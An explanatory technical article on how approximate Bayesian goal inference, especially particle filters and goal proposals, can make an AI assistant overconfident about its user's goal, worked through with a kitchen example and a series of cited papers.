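# How approximate inference makes an assistant confidently wrong about what its user wants

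## Inferring a goal from behaviour, and why the calculation is approximated

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do and say. An AI assistant has to do this by calculation, and the standard method is to list the goals its user might have, give each one a probability, and revise the probabilities as the user acts. The revised probabilities are called the goal posterior. The assistant has good reason to ask before acting if it gives a goal a probability of 50 per cent, but little reason if it gives that goal 99 per cent.

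The full calculation usually takes too long to run, so working systems approximate it with a shorter one. The shorter calculation can produce near-certainty where the full one would have left real doubt.

### Bayes' rule over goals

The rule for revising the probabilities is Bayes' rule. For a goal g and observed actions a:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any evidence. P(a | g) is the likelihood, how probable these actions would be if the user had that goal. The sum in the denominator runs over every goal g′ on the list and makes the results add up to one. A goal gains probability when the actions are more likely under it than under the other goals.

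A user at home might want tea, coffee, soup or a hot-water bottle. The user fills the kettle, opens a cupboard in the bedroom, then walks past the coffee jar. The numbers below are invented.

| Goal | Prior | Fills kettle | Opens bedroom cupboard | Walks past coffee jar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0036 |
| Coffee | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00021 |
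| Soup | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| Hot-water bottle | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.012 |

Multiplying along each row assumes that the three actions are independent of one another once the goal is fixed. The products sum to 0.01611, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. The assistant can also do the division after every action and watch its belief move:

| Goal | Prior | After the kettle | After the cupboard | After the coffee jar |
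|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Coffee | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Soup | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hot-water bottle | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

(Some columns do not add to exactly one because of rounding.) Nearly all of the change in the probabilities comes from the cupboard. Someone who wants a hot-water bottle is thirty times as likely to open it as someone who wants anything else on the list, so seeing it opened raises the probability of that goal from 0.06 to 0.67. The coffee jar does not help distinguish tea from the hot-water bottle. Both become slightly more probable because coffee becomes less probable.

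The last column is the exact posterior over the user's goals, which is what Bayes' rule gives under the assistant's own model of the user, computed without approximation. The arithmetic is exact, but the priors and likelihoods may still be wrong.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Nobody can write down a likelihood for every action and every goal, so an assistant needs a rule that generates them. The usual rule is that people tend to do what is cheap, in time or effort, for the goal they have. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives it in this form, simplified here to leave out the user's beliefs:

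P(a | g) = exp(−β Q_g(a)) / Σ exp(−β Q_g(a′))

Q_g(a) is the estimated cost of the best plan for goal g that starts with action a, and the sum runs over all the actions open to the user. Under this formula, the Boltzmann likelihood, the probability of an action falls exponentially with its cost, at a rate set by the rationality parameter β. Suppose the user has two options whose costs differ by one unit. With β at 0, the modelled user picks at random. With β at 1, the user takes the lower-cost option 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent at 2 and over 99 per cent at 5. The same small detour is therefore weak evidence against a goal when β is low and close to proof when β is high, so the designer's choice of β determines how quickly the assistant becomes sure.

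Some designers fit β to data. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that infers which target a person is steering a cursor towards. The designers tuned the inference on 1,968 cursor paths with known targets and got a β of 10. That value applies only to their system, because β multiplies a cost and every system measures cost in its own units.

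Computing a likelihood this way means solving the user's planning problem and then reasoning backwards from the action to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people understand one another. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. A Boltzmann-style model that allowed the dot to change goals matched the average ratings closely. The most informative mazes differed only in whether a wall had a gap in it. When the dot walked around a wall that it could have walked through, participants rated the goal on the far side as less likely early on, since a dot heading there would have taken the short cut. What an action implies about the goal depends on the alternatives the actor passed up,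 which inverse planning takes into account and a simple rule such as "the goal is whatever the dot is moving towards" does not. However, the experiment tested whether the model matched human observers' judgements, while the makers of an assistant care about whether it matches what the user actually wanted.

### When only the human knows the objective

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built goal inference into a game between a human and a robot, which researchers also call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, determined by a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The human observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a prior over it. At each step, both players see the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did.

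In the assistance game, the robot shares the human's reward as its objective, whatever that reward turns out to be. Learning about θ doesn't change this objective and only makes the robot better at serving it. Without the shared reward, a robot that learned from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, and adopted that goal as its own, would get coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker under uncertainty. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state of the world and its belief about θ, without keeping the history. This is convenient for a designer, but it makes errors in the belief serious, because a robot that discards the history can't use it to recover something important that its belief has dropped.

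The game also gives the human a reason to teach. A person may do something inefficient, such as showing the robot where the spare coffee is, because it is informative. The kitchen example leaves this out and treats the user as part of the surroundings, with a fixed but hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is a special case of their framework. An assistant that applies an ordinary Boltzmann likelihood to someone who is deliberately demonstrating will misread the demonstration.

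### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

The calculation is easy with four possible goals. But if a user may or may not want each of twenty things, there are over a million possible combinations, and some goals do not come from a finite list at all. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Bayesian methods have typically used a finite set of candidate goals or simple symbolic ones. The paper's own system represents goals as open-ended Python programs, which are impossible to list in full.

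Each goal also brings its own planning problem, because computing Q_g(a), the cost of a best plan, requires finding that plan. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that an observer who assumes optimal users would need a complete solution for every goal in advance, which they call "deeply intractable" outside the simplest domains. Models that apply the Boltzmann rule to whole courses of action face a similar computational problem, because they need a normalising constant for each goal that depends on every path the user could have taken. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) describes this constant as difficult to estimate and fits a simpler distribution over goals instead.

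Then there are the plans themselves, which the assistant cannot see. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a user who searches a little way ahead, acts on the partial plan, and searches again. Their posterior is

P(g | o) ∝ P(g) Σ Π P(o′ | s′) P(s′ | s, a) P(a | s, p) P(p | s, p₋, g)

Here s is the state of the world, a the action, p the user's current plan and p₋ the plan before it; s′ is the next state and o′ what the assistant observes of it. The product runs over time steps. The sum takes the most computation because it covers every sequence of states, actions and plans that could have produced the observations. If the user could hold any of five plans at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million plan sequences for a single goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the sum with a particle filter, an algorithm that tracks a limited number of weighted guesses. The user's beliefs are also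 unknown if the user may be mistaken about the world, so *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* infers beliefs and goals together.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the main results for networks of linked random variables, a format that covers most models of this kind. Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. In 1993 Dagum and Luby showed that guaranteeing an approximate answer within a set margin of the true probability is also NP-hard. Randomised algorithms cannot provide this guarantee quickly either, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

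These are worst-case results. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state the hardness result for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Huggins explains that when no event is vastly more likely under some circumstances than under others, they have a randomised algorithm that is fast and comes with a guarantee. In the kitchen example, the largest ratio between an event's probabilities under different circumstances is 30, for the cupboard. A high β pushes the probability of costly actions towards zero and raises these ratios, so the guarantee may no longer apply to a model of a very consistent user.

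Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, conclude that approximation is "neither panacea nor placebo". They also complain, fairly, that the word is vague. It can mean finding an explanation that is almost as probable as the best one, resembles it, or is likely to be it, and success in one sense does not imply success in another. Sampling and taking a majority vote, for instance, can require exponentially many samples, though a few are enough when the network is simple and the hidden variables seldom change which explanation is best. An assistant that must decide whether to ask the user also needs an accurate probability for the explanation it picks, which picking the right one does not guarantee.

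Goal inference can become intractable when the user wants several things at once. In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel (2010) showed that the maze models of Baker and colleagues, which never attribute more than one goal at a time, are tractable. He then let the actor pursue several goals together, like a boy searching the kitchen who is hungry and also wants something sweet, and proved that inference becomes NP-hard. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013) worked out which restrictions help, and Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) summarise the results in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*. Inference is tractable if each goal can take few values and either the user has few simultaneous goals or one overall answer is clearly the most probable. Restricting the number of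 observed actions is not known to make inference tractable. The condition about a clear answer is of limited use to an assistant, because it applies only when there is already little doubt about what the user wants.

### Three ways to be confidently wrong

An assistant can reason correctly from misleading evidence and still be wrong about the goal. Blokpoel reproduces a maze in which human observers and the model both favour goal B early on and goal A a few steps later. The early judgement was sound given the evidence at that point. In the kitchen example, assigning tea a probability of 0.56 was correct after the user filled the kettle, even if they wanted a hot-water bottle all along. If the model is accurate, about one in four users who perform all three actions want something other than the hot-water bottle, and bringing them one would be a reasonable mistake.

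Model misspecification is a different fault, in which the user model or the list of goals is wrong, so even the exact posterior misleads. Suppose this user keeps the tea in the bedroom cupboard, and someone who wants tea opens it with probability 0.5, not the 0.02 the assistant assumes. A correct model would give tea a probability of 0.88. The assistant calculates correctly from its own model but still reports 0.74 for the hot-water bottle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a player in a puzzle game uses a key too early and can no longer reach the gem it was after. Methods that assume goals always remain achievable cannot infer the player's goal from such a failure.

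Approximation error is the gap between the goal posterior the assistant computes and the exact posterior. Suppose the assistant has a correct user model but saves computation by keeping only the two most probable goals after the kettle, tea and coffee. The hot-water bottle has a probability of 0.06 at that point, so dropping it looks harmless. When the user opens the bedroom cupboard, the action is equally improbable under both remaining goals, so their probabilities don't change. The coffee jar then counts against coffee, and the assistant finishes with 0.94 on tea. The exact posterior for tea is 0.22, so the assistant is badly overconfident even though the evidence supported the right goal.

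*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) isolates this kind of error in a robot that infers another agent's goal and plans around it. One version of the robot plans with the full posterior, and another uses only a point estimate taken from that same posterior. At an intersection, the point-estimate version committed to aggressive manoeuvres, and at times both agents entered together and had to brake. The full-posterior version was safer and more efficient there. In another scenario it was also safer, but the robot did slightly worse on its own objective.

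The three failures look alike to the user, who sees a confident assistant fetch the wrong thing. Further observation can correct misleading evidence, but it does little for an assistant that has already deleted the right goal, and extra computing power does not fix a bad user model. In working systems, the causes are not always separate. *Understanding approximation for Bayesian inference in neural networks*, a thesis on a different class of models, examines unintended interactions between the model, the approximating distribution, the optimisation algorithm and the data. An approximation that performs well with one model may do badly with another.

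### Two senses of overconfidence

An assistant can be overconfident relative to the exact posterior, meaning that its approximation makes it more certain than its model and evidence warrant. It can also be overconfident relative to its hit rate, as when the goals it calls 90 per cent probable turn out to be right less than 90 per cent of the time. Agreement between stated probabilities and results is called calibration.

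The assistant that does not know about the tea in the bedroom matches its exact posterior perfectly but is poorly calibrated for users with that habit. It gives the hot-water bottle a probability of 0.74, but those users would want one only about 12 per cent of the time. An assistant can also be overconfident relative to its exact posterior and yet well calibrated by luck. This would happen if a shortcut turned 0.74 into 0.90 and nine in ten such users did want a hot-water bottle.

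Accuracy figures alone do not reveal either problem. On 194 paths held back from tuning, the cursor system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* identified the right target 74.6 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2 per cent at the halfway point and 98.7 per cent at three quarters. If it assigned its top target a probability of about 0.75 at the quarter mark, its confidence matched its accuracy on average, but if it assigned 0.95, it was badly overconfident with the same accuracy.

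Shortcuts can also make an assistant underconfident. If it saved time by ignoring the user's walk past the coffee jar, it would leave the probability of the hot-water bottle at 0.67 and coffee at 0.12, whereas the exact posterior gives 0.74 and 0.01. The likely result is a needless question about coffee.

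## How a particle filter loses the right goal

A particle filter, or sequential Monte Carlo algorithm, tracks a set of guesses called particles, each with a weight that changes as the user acts. To find the probability of a goal, the assistant adds up the weights of the particles that have that goal. The amount of computation depends on how many particles the filter keeps, not on how many explanations are possible, so the method suits problems that are too large for the exact sum. But a goal with no particles gets a probability of exactly zero.

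### One run of the filter

The filter starts by drawing particles at random from the prior. Suppose the assistant in the kitchen example draws ten and gets five for tea, three for coffee, one for soup and one for the hot-water bottle. Each starts with a weight of 0.1. After every action, the filter updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

| Goal | Particles | Weight of each at the start | After the kettle | After the cupboard |
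|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 5 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.027 |
| Coffee | 3 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.020 |
| Soup | 1 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| Hot-water bottle | 1 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.800 |
| Effective sample size | | 10 | 9.3 | 1.6 |

The last row measures how evenly the particles share the weight:

Effective sample size = 1 / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of particles when all the weights are equal, and it equals one when a single particle holds all the weight. Here the bedroom cupboard observation reduces it from 9.3 to 1.6. A few particles now hold almost all the weight, which is called weight degeneracy. Vieira and Wilkinson (2016) point out in *Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models* that weight degeneracy harms both accuracy and speed, because the estimate depends on very few particles while the computer keeps updating all the others.

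The usual remedy is resampling. The filter draws ten new particles from the old set, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and then makes the weights equal again. Particles with high weights get several copies, and those with low weights tend to disappear. A common rule is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as half the number of particles (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2013, *Fight sample degeneracy and impoverishment in particle filters*). In the table, it falls below that threshold after the cupboard but not after the kettle.

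Resampling corrects degeneracy by discarding distinct hypotheses, a loss called impoverishment. Li and colleagues write that more serious degeneracy leads to more serious impoverishment. The simplest scheme, multinomial resampling, makes each of the ten draws independently. After the cupboard, it would have a 0.24 probability of deleting every tea particle. With probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, all ten draws would land on the hot-water bottle, and the filter would report that goal as certain when the exact posterior at that point is 0.67. The effective sample size would also return to ten, since it counts ten copies of one guess as ten particles. The Biips software, described in *Biips* (Todeschini, Caron and colleagues, 2014), has a version of the measure that pools particles descended from the same ancestor, and that version would equal one here.

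### Missing the goal at the first draw

That run included the hot-water bottle, but most runs would miss it. The goal has a prior of 0.05, so ten independent draws miss it with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If the particles are then split among the other three goals in proportion to their priors, the filter gives tea a final probability of 0.88, while the exact posterior is 0.22.

The filter is also wrong when its draw includes the hot-water bottle. The single particle in the table represents a tenth of the belief, twice the goal's prior share, so after the coffee jar the filter gives the goal a probability of 0.85, while the exact posterior is 0.74. Any set of ten particles gives either zero or a probability above 0.74.

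Adding particles makes the filter less likely to miss the right goal, but rarer goals require more of them. The filter needs 90 particles to bring the chance of missing the hot-water bottle below 1 per cent, and about 4,600 to do the same for a goal with a prior of one in a thousand.

### Why a fixed goal is a hard case

Particle filters have a good record of tracking moving objects, such as vehicles. Between observations, each particle moves at random, so new hypotheses keep appearing. Kantas, Doucet and colleagues (2014), in *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models*, explain that in many such systems the influence of the starting point also fades exponentially fast. An early mistake about the vehicle's position soon stops mattering, and the error in its estimated current position stays bounded however long the filter runs.

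A quantity that never changes has neither advantage. If the designer attaches it to each particle and runs a standard filter, the filter draws values for it only at the start. Later resampling can remove values but cannot add any, and eventually only one is left. Kantas and colleagues call this "clearly a poor approach" and say many practitioners seem to have overlooked the problem. The variance of the estimate grows without limit as observations accumulate, even when the fixed quantity is the only unknown, so the problem does not come from having to track plans or positions at the same time. The variance grows faster the more dimensions the quantity has.

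A user's goal usually stays fixed during a task and influences every plan and action. Todeschini and colleagues warn that when one hidden variable directly affects many others, as the goal does here, degeneracy may be too severe for acceptable results.

Particle filters that cannot recover a goal once every particle has lost it are still in use. *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses one to infer, from pushes and spoken directions, where a person wants a small robotic airship to go. Each particle combines a destination with a shape for the path. Random noise varies the shape, but each particle keeps the destination it drew at the start. The filter sets a minimum likelihood for a spoken direction, so a destination on the wrong side loses weight without being ruled out. This protects a destination only while some particle still holds it. The system identified the intended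 goal within five interactions in 86 per cent of 300 trials. If the list of destinations is short, the initial draw will rarely miss one, and repeated resampling is the greater risk. This filter resamples at every step and spreads the evidence from a single push over several steps.

### Losing a goal with no evidence against it

Resampling can eliminate a goal even when the user has done nothing to count against it. Suppose a share p of the particles hold tea, the rest hold the hot-water bottle, and all the weights are equal. A simple measure of diversity is the chance that two particles picked at random, with replacement, hold different goals, which is 2p(1 − p). Multinomial resampling makes N independent draws, so the new share p′ has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. It follows that

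E[2p′(1 − p′)] = 2p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N)

Each round of resampling therefore removes a fraction 1/N of the diversity on average. With 20 particles, the loss is 5 per cent a round, so after 50 rounds 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, is left. If the particles started evenly split between the two goals, all 20 will by then have the same goal in roughly nine runs out of ten. The filter then assigns that goal a probability of 1, even though the user has given it no information. The goal is equally likely to be tea or the hot-water bottle. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

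Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, studied the family tree that resampling creates, in which the particles' lines of descent merge into a single ancestor when traced back in time. They proved that if resampling is multinomial and the likelihoods stay within fixed limits, the expected number of steps back to that ancestor is at most a constant times N log N, where N is the number of particles, however long the filter runs. Every particle inherits its ancestor's goal, so on a long enough task the filter ends with one goal. Doubling the particles slightly more than doubles the bound on the number of steps. The constant in the proof grows as the weights become more uneven. Jacob and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, because uneven weights should make the lines merge sooner.

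Systematic resampling largely avoids drift. It lays the particles end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its weight. It then places N evenly spaced pointers along the line, starting from one random point. Each particle gets as many copies as there are pointers on its stretch. When the weights are equal, every stretch contains exactly one pointer, so no particle is lost.

When the weights differ, systematic resampling still gives each particle N times its weight in copies, rounded up or down. Had the assistant resampled after the kettle, the hot-water bottle would have kept at least one copy, because its weight of 0.118 exceeds the pointer spacing of 0.1. Multinomial resampling would have deleted it with probability 0.29. After the cupboard, the tea particles have a combined weight of 0.133 and keep at least one copy if they lie side by side. Coffee, with a weight of 0.06,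 survives 60 per cent of the time. Systematic resampling thus removes the losses due to chance in the draw, but it still discards goals whose weight is low at resampling. The experiments by Jacob and colleagues indicate that family trees under other schemes also stay within similar limits when the weights vary.

### How many particles are enough

A filter that draws its goals once and never adds any is doing a form of importance sampling, which means drawing from one distribution, the proposal, and reweighting the draws to represent another, the target. Here the proposal is the prior and the target is the goal posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of draws needed is roughly exp(D), where

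D = Σ P(g | a) log [P(g | a) / P(g)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence changed each goal's probability, averaged over the posterior. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with D. When the evidence barely changes the probabilities, D is near zero and a few draws are enough. D is large when the evidence points to a goal that was unlikely under the prior.

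For the kitchen, D is 1.77 and exp(D) is about 6, which looks too low because ten draws usually miss the right goal. The formula is precise only when the logarithm varies little between hypotheses. In the kitchen its standard deviation is 1.6, enough to change the result by a factor of five in either direction.

The formula becomes more informative in large problems. Suppose the assistant must infer ten independent preferences, each with the kitchen's numbers. The divergences add up to 17.7, and the required sample is about 50 million. (An assistant that knew the preferences were independent could treat them one at a time and do the exact sum over four goals for each.)

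Chatterjee and Diaconis also worked out what happens below the threshold when an estimate rescales the weights to add up to one, as a filter does. Their result concerns the group of hypotheses whose probability the evidence raised by less than a certain factor. If the sample is too small by a factor of e^t, the estimate gives this group a probability of exactly one, except in a fraction of runs no larger than e^(−t/2). The group's true posterior probability may be much lower. In the ten-preference example, 125,000 draws is about 400 times too few, so at least 95 runs in 100 would put all the probability on combinations to which the exact posterior gives only 0.28. The same overconfidence occurs in the smaller, single-kitchen example when ten draws miss the hot-water bottle. The filter then gives a probability of one to the user wanting tea, coffee or soup, while the exact posterior gives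 0.26.

Earlier analyses set the sample size by the variance of the weights, which can give a much larger number. When sequences of 100 fair-coin tosses are reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the divergence formula gives about 3,700 samples and the variance formula about 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting*, a 2026 paper on rare events, attributes such gaps to rare, very large weights, which dominate a variance but have less effect on an average of logarithms. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) derived minimum sample sizes from several measures of distance and found that the divergence and the variance both give sharper limits than the symmetric measures he tried.

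A designer cannot use the formula directly to choose the number of particles, because D depends on the posterior, which the assistant cannot compute. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this limitation. But because the required number of particles grows exponentially with D, improving the proposal helps more than adding particles. A proposal that took the open cupboard into account would draw the hot-water bottle more often and so lower D.

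### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a particle filter called Sequential Inverse Plan Search for users who plan a little way ahead, act, and plan again. Each particle holds a goal, a partial plan for reaching it, and the states and actions that the plan predicts. When an observation arrives, the algorithm extends each particle by one step and multiplies that particle's weight by the probability of the observation given the predicted state. It runs the planner only for particles whose plan has run out or no longer fits the predicted state, which keeps the computation small.

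Pairing goals with plans creates another way to lose a goal. The experiments assumed observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on numerical quantities such as a position in a maze, so a particle that predicts the square next to the observed one has its weight cut by a factor of about 3,000 relative to one that predicts the right square. A particle with the right goal but a plan that turns one step too early is almost eliminated. If every sampled plan for a goal mispredicts the user's position like this, the goal disappears even though the user's route was a reasonable way to reach it.

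The algorithm resamples when the effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of particles, falls below a set threshold. It then tries to rejuvenate each particle, which means changing it in a way that restores variety while respecting the posterior. It has two moves for this:

- The goal move proposes a new goal, favouring those that a rough distance estimate puts close to the last observed state, and samples a complete new course of plans and actions for it.
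- The replanning move keeps the goal. It picks a moment near the point where the particle's predictions parted from the observations and proposes a new plan from there.

The goal move and the replanning move are both Metropolis–Hastings steps. The algorithm accepts a change with a probability that depends on how well the new version explains the observations compared with the old one, corrected for how likely the move is to propose each version from the other. The goal move can bring back a goal that resampling removed, and the replanning move keeps a good goal from being discarded because of a bad plan.

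Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used rejuvenation to illustrate backtracking and failed plans, with 30 particles per goal and a one-in-four chance of choosing the goal move. Their main accuracy and speed tests used ten particles per goal, a threshold of one quarter and no rejuvenation. They explain that rejuvenation is hard to tune and can slow the algorithm with extra planning, but is necessary for highly sub-optimal and failed plans. The main tests therefore measured a version that cannot recover a lost goal, on optimal routes and on routes generated by the planning model the filter assumed. The filter is more likely to need rejuvenation when real users wander or change their minds.

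### Giving every goal its own particles

The simplest protection is to assign particles to goals instead of drawing the goals at random. In the kitchen, four particles are enough, one for each goal. Each particle starts with its goal's prior as its weight, and reweighting then produces the exact posterior. Ten particles drawn at random miss the right goal six times in ten. Using more than one particle per goal helps only when the filter also has to sample something else, such as the plan.

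The tests of Sequential Inverse Plan Search used ten particles per goal on average, so the initial draw is no longer a concern. Even if 200 particles were drawn at random among 20 equally likely goals, a given goal would get none only about four times in 100,000. But the algorithm resamples across the whole set, so no goal is guaranteed any particles afterwards. The four-particle kitchen filter could lose a goal the same way. After the coffee jar, its effective sample size is 1.7, below half of four, and multinomial resampling would delete tea with probability 0.36 even though the weights were exactly right.

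The allotment therefore needs a second rule, which is to resample only among plans for the same goal and use each goal's total weight as the belief in that goal. Kantas and colleagues describe a general method of this kind, SMC², which runs a separate particle filter for every candidate value of the fixed quantity. Its main drawback is that longer tasks need more particles to compare the goals equally well. Under favourable conditions, the relative variance of each filter's likelihood estimate grows in proportion to the number of observations divided by the number of particles. Kantas and colleagues conclude that the method cannot run indefinitely with a fixed amount of computation per observation. A kitchen task with four goals and a few dozen actions is short enough that this doesn't matter much. But if a user may or may not want each of twenty things, using ten particles for every combination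 would take more than ten million particles.

### Calculating part of the answer exactly

If fixing the goal makes the rest of the problem simple enough to solve by formula, the filter's particles only need to represent goals. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization. It reduces the variance of the filter's estimates because exact averages replace random draws.

*Goal Inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2025) uses a Rao-Blackwellized particle filter to infer where a moving agent is heading, how close it needs to get and when it means to arrive. Once those three things are fixed, the model treats the agent's motion as linear with Gaussian noise. A Kalman filter, the standard exact method for such motion, can then track the position, so the particles represent only the intent. In 100 simulated trials with 1,200 particles, the final estimate of the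 goal's position was off by 0.23 metres on average. The simulated agents followed the equations of motion that the filter assumed.

This removes the danger of losing a good goal because of an unlucky plan, but goals can still disappear from the set of particles. Each particle keeps the same intent for as long as it lasts, so the filter needs many particles, as Wang and colleagues note. When the effective sample size gets too low, their filter keeps a set number of the heaviest particles, copies them in proportion to weight, and fills the slots left over by rounding with particles whose intents are drawn at random. These random draws can bring back a lost goal. The new particles get the same weight as the others, however badly they fit the path so far, so the filter is briefly less certain than the evidence warrants. For an assistant that can ask questions, this is a safer error than overconfidence.

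### Moving particles to other goals

Filters for continuous quantities often restore variety by adding a little random noise to each particle after resampling, which Li and colleagues discuss as "roughening". This makes sense for a position, but not for a goal such as tea, which has no nearby values. Noise also changes the model by treating a fixed quantity as if it drifted, and Kantas and colleagues write that the resulting bias is difficult to quantify. Rejuvenating the particles with Metropolis–Hastings steps, often called resample-move, avoids that bias.

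Suppose all ten particles in the kitchen example have ended up on tea, and the filter proposes moving each one to one of the other three goals, chosen at random. The product of prior and likelihoods is 0.012 for the hot-water bottle and 0.0036 for tea, so the filter always accepts a proposed move to the hot-water bottle. It accepts a move to soup 8 per cent of the time and a move to coffee 6 per cent. A single round puts at least one particle on the hot-water bottle with probability 0.98, and further rounds bring the share of particles on each goal closer to the exact posterior.

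That comparison requires the likelihood of the user's actions with the kettle, the cupboard and the coffee jar under the new goal. The filter therefore has to keep a record of what the user did, and each check takes more computation as the record grows. Designers can limit the computation by revising only the goal and the last few steps of each particle's history. Kantas and colleagues warn that the filter then relies on older histories that have collapsed to a few ancestors, and that results can differ noticeably between runs. The goal move in Sequential Inverse Plan Search has a related weakness because it samples the new course of action without using the observations. After a long task, the new course will rarely match the user's actual path, so the algorithm will usually reject it unless the existing particles also fit badly.

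Rejuvenation also has to start at the right time. Sequential Inverse Plan Search starts it when the effective sample size is low, which can fail when no particle has the right goal. For example, ten kitchen particles might all miss the hot-water bottle, with five on tea, three on coffee and two on soup. The bedroom cupboard does not distinguish between these goals, so the effective sample size stays at 8.8. The coffee jar lowers it only to 6.4, so rejuvenation never starts. In the run that did include the right goal, the effective sample size fell to 1.6.

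*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a filter with a more suitable trigger, although it tracks the hidden state of an environment rather than a user's goal. The filter rejuvenates when the total weight after an observation, before rescaling, falls below a set level, which happens when no particle explains the observation well. In the kitchen, such a rule could trigger rejuvenation at the cupboard, since every surviving goal gives that action a likelihood of only 0.02.

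Another option is to rejuvenate at every step. *Language and Experience* (2025) does this with 20 candidate theories of a task, using experience and what other people have said to guide the changes. The algorithm uses the same score to accept changes and to weight the theories, and it returns only the best one. That works as a search, but reading the weights as probabilities would count the same evidence more than once.

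A rejuvenation move can only restore goals that its proposal can generate. In Sequential Inverse Plan Search, these goals come from a fixed list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose new goals while the user is still working, so the particles can include goals the designer didn't list.

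## Goals the assistant never considered

When a user's possible goals are too numerous to list, the assistant uses a proposal to generate some of them. The proposal might rely on word statistics, records of past requests or a language model. The assistant then assigns probabilities only to the goals that the proposal generated.

### Where the missing probability goes

Bayes' rule divides by a sum over goals. If the sum leaves out goals whose exact posterior probabilities total m, the remaining probabilities still add up to one, so each is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − m). In the kitchen example, a proposal that omits the hot-water bottle raises the other three probabilities by a factor of 3.9. The probability of tea becomes 0.88, as it did when the particle filter missed the hot-water bottle.

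Before the user does anything, leaving the hot-water bottle out of the possible goals makes the probabilities of the other goals only 5 per cent higher than they should be. Once the user opens the bedroom cupboard, those probabilities are three times what they should be.

The listed goals also keep the correct probabilities relative to each other. Tea is 17 times as probable as coffee whether or not the hot-water bottle is on the list, so a designer who checks how the assistant ranks the listed goals will find nothing wrong. Leaving the bottle off lowers the sum from 0.016 to 0.004, but normalising discards the sum.

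### Correcting for the proposal

A proposal suggests some goals more often than their probability warrants. The assistant can correct for this by giving each suggested goal an importance weight:

w(g) = P(g) × P(a | g) / Q(g)

Q(g) is the probability that the proposal suggests goal g. If the proposal suggests a goal twice as often as it should, each suggestion counts half as much. Suppose a proposal reacts to the filled kettle by suggesting mostly hot drinks:

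| Goal | Prior × likelihoods | Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.0036 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Coffee | 0.00021 | 0.30 | 0.0007 |
| Soup | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Hot-water bottle | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The weights are right on average, because the hot-water bottle turns up in 2 per cent of draws with a weight of 0.6 and so contributes the correct 0.012. But no single run of ten draws can produce the exact posterior of 0.74. With probability 0.82 the run contains no hot-water bottle, and the assistant gives that goal a probability of zero. If the run does contain one, the assistant gives the goal a probability of at least 0.91. The assistant needs 228 draws to bring the chance of missing the goal below 1 per cent.

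If Q(g) is zero, extra draws do not help, because the proposal never draws g and the weight applies only to goals that have been drawn. As the sample grows, the estimate converges to the posterior over the goals that the proposal can draw, and the assistant reports 0.88 for tea more and more consistently.

### The Block Words study

An assistant can recover missed goals by proposing new ones after every action, based on what the user has just done. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search in this way and tests it on Block Words, a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the word they are spelling.

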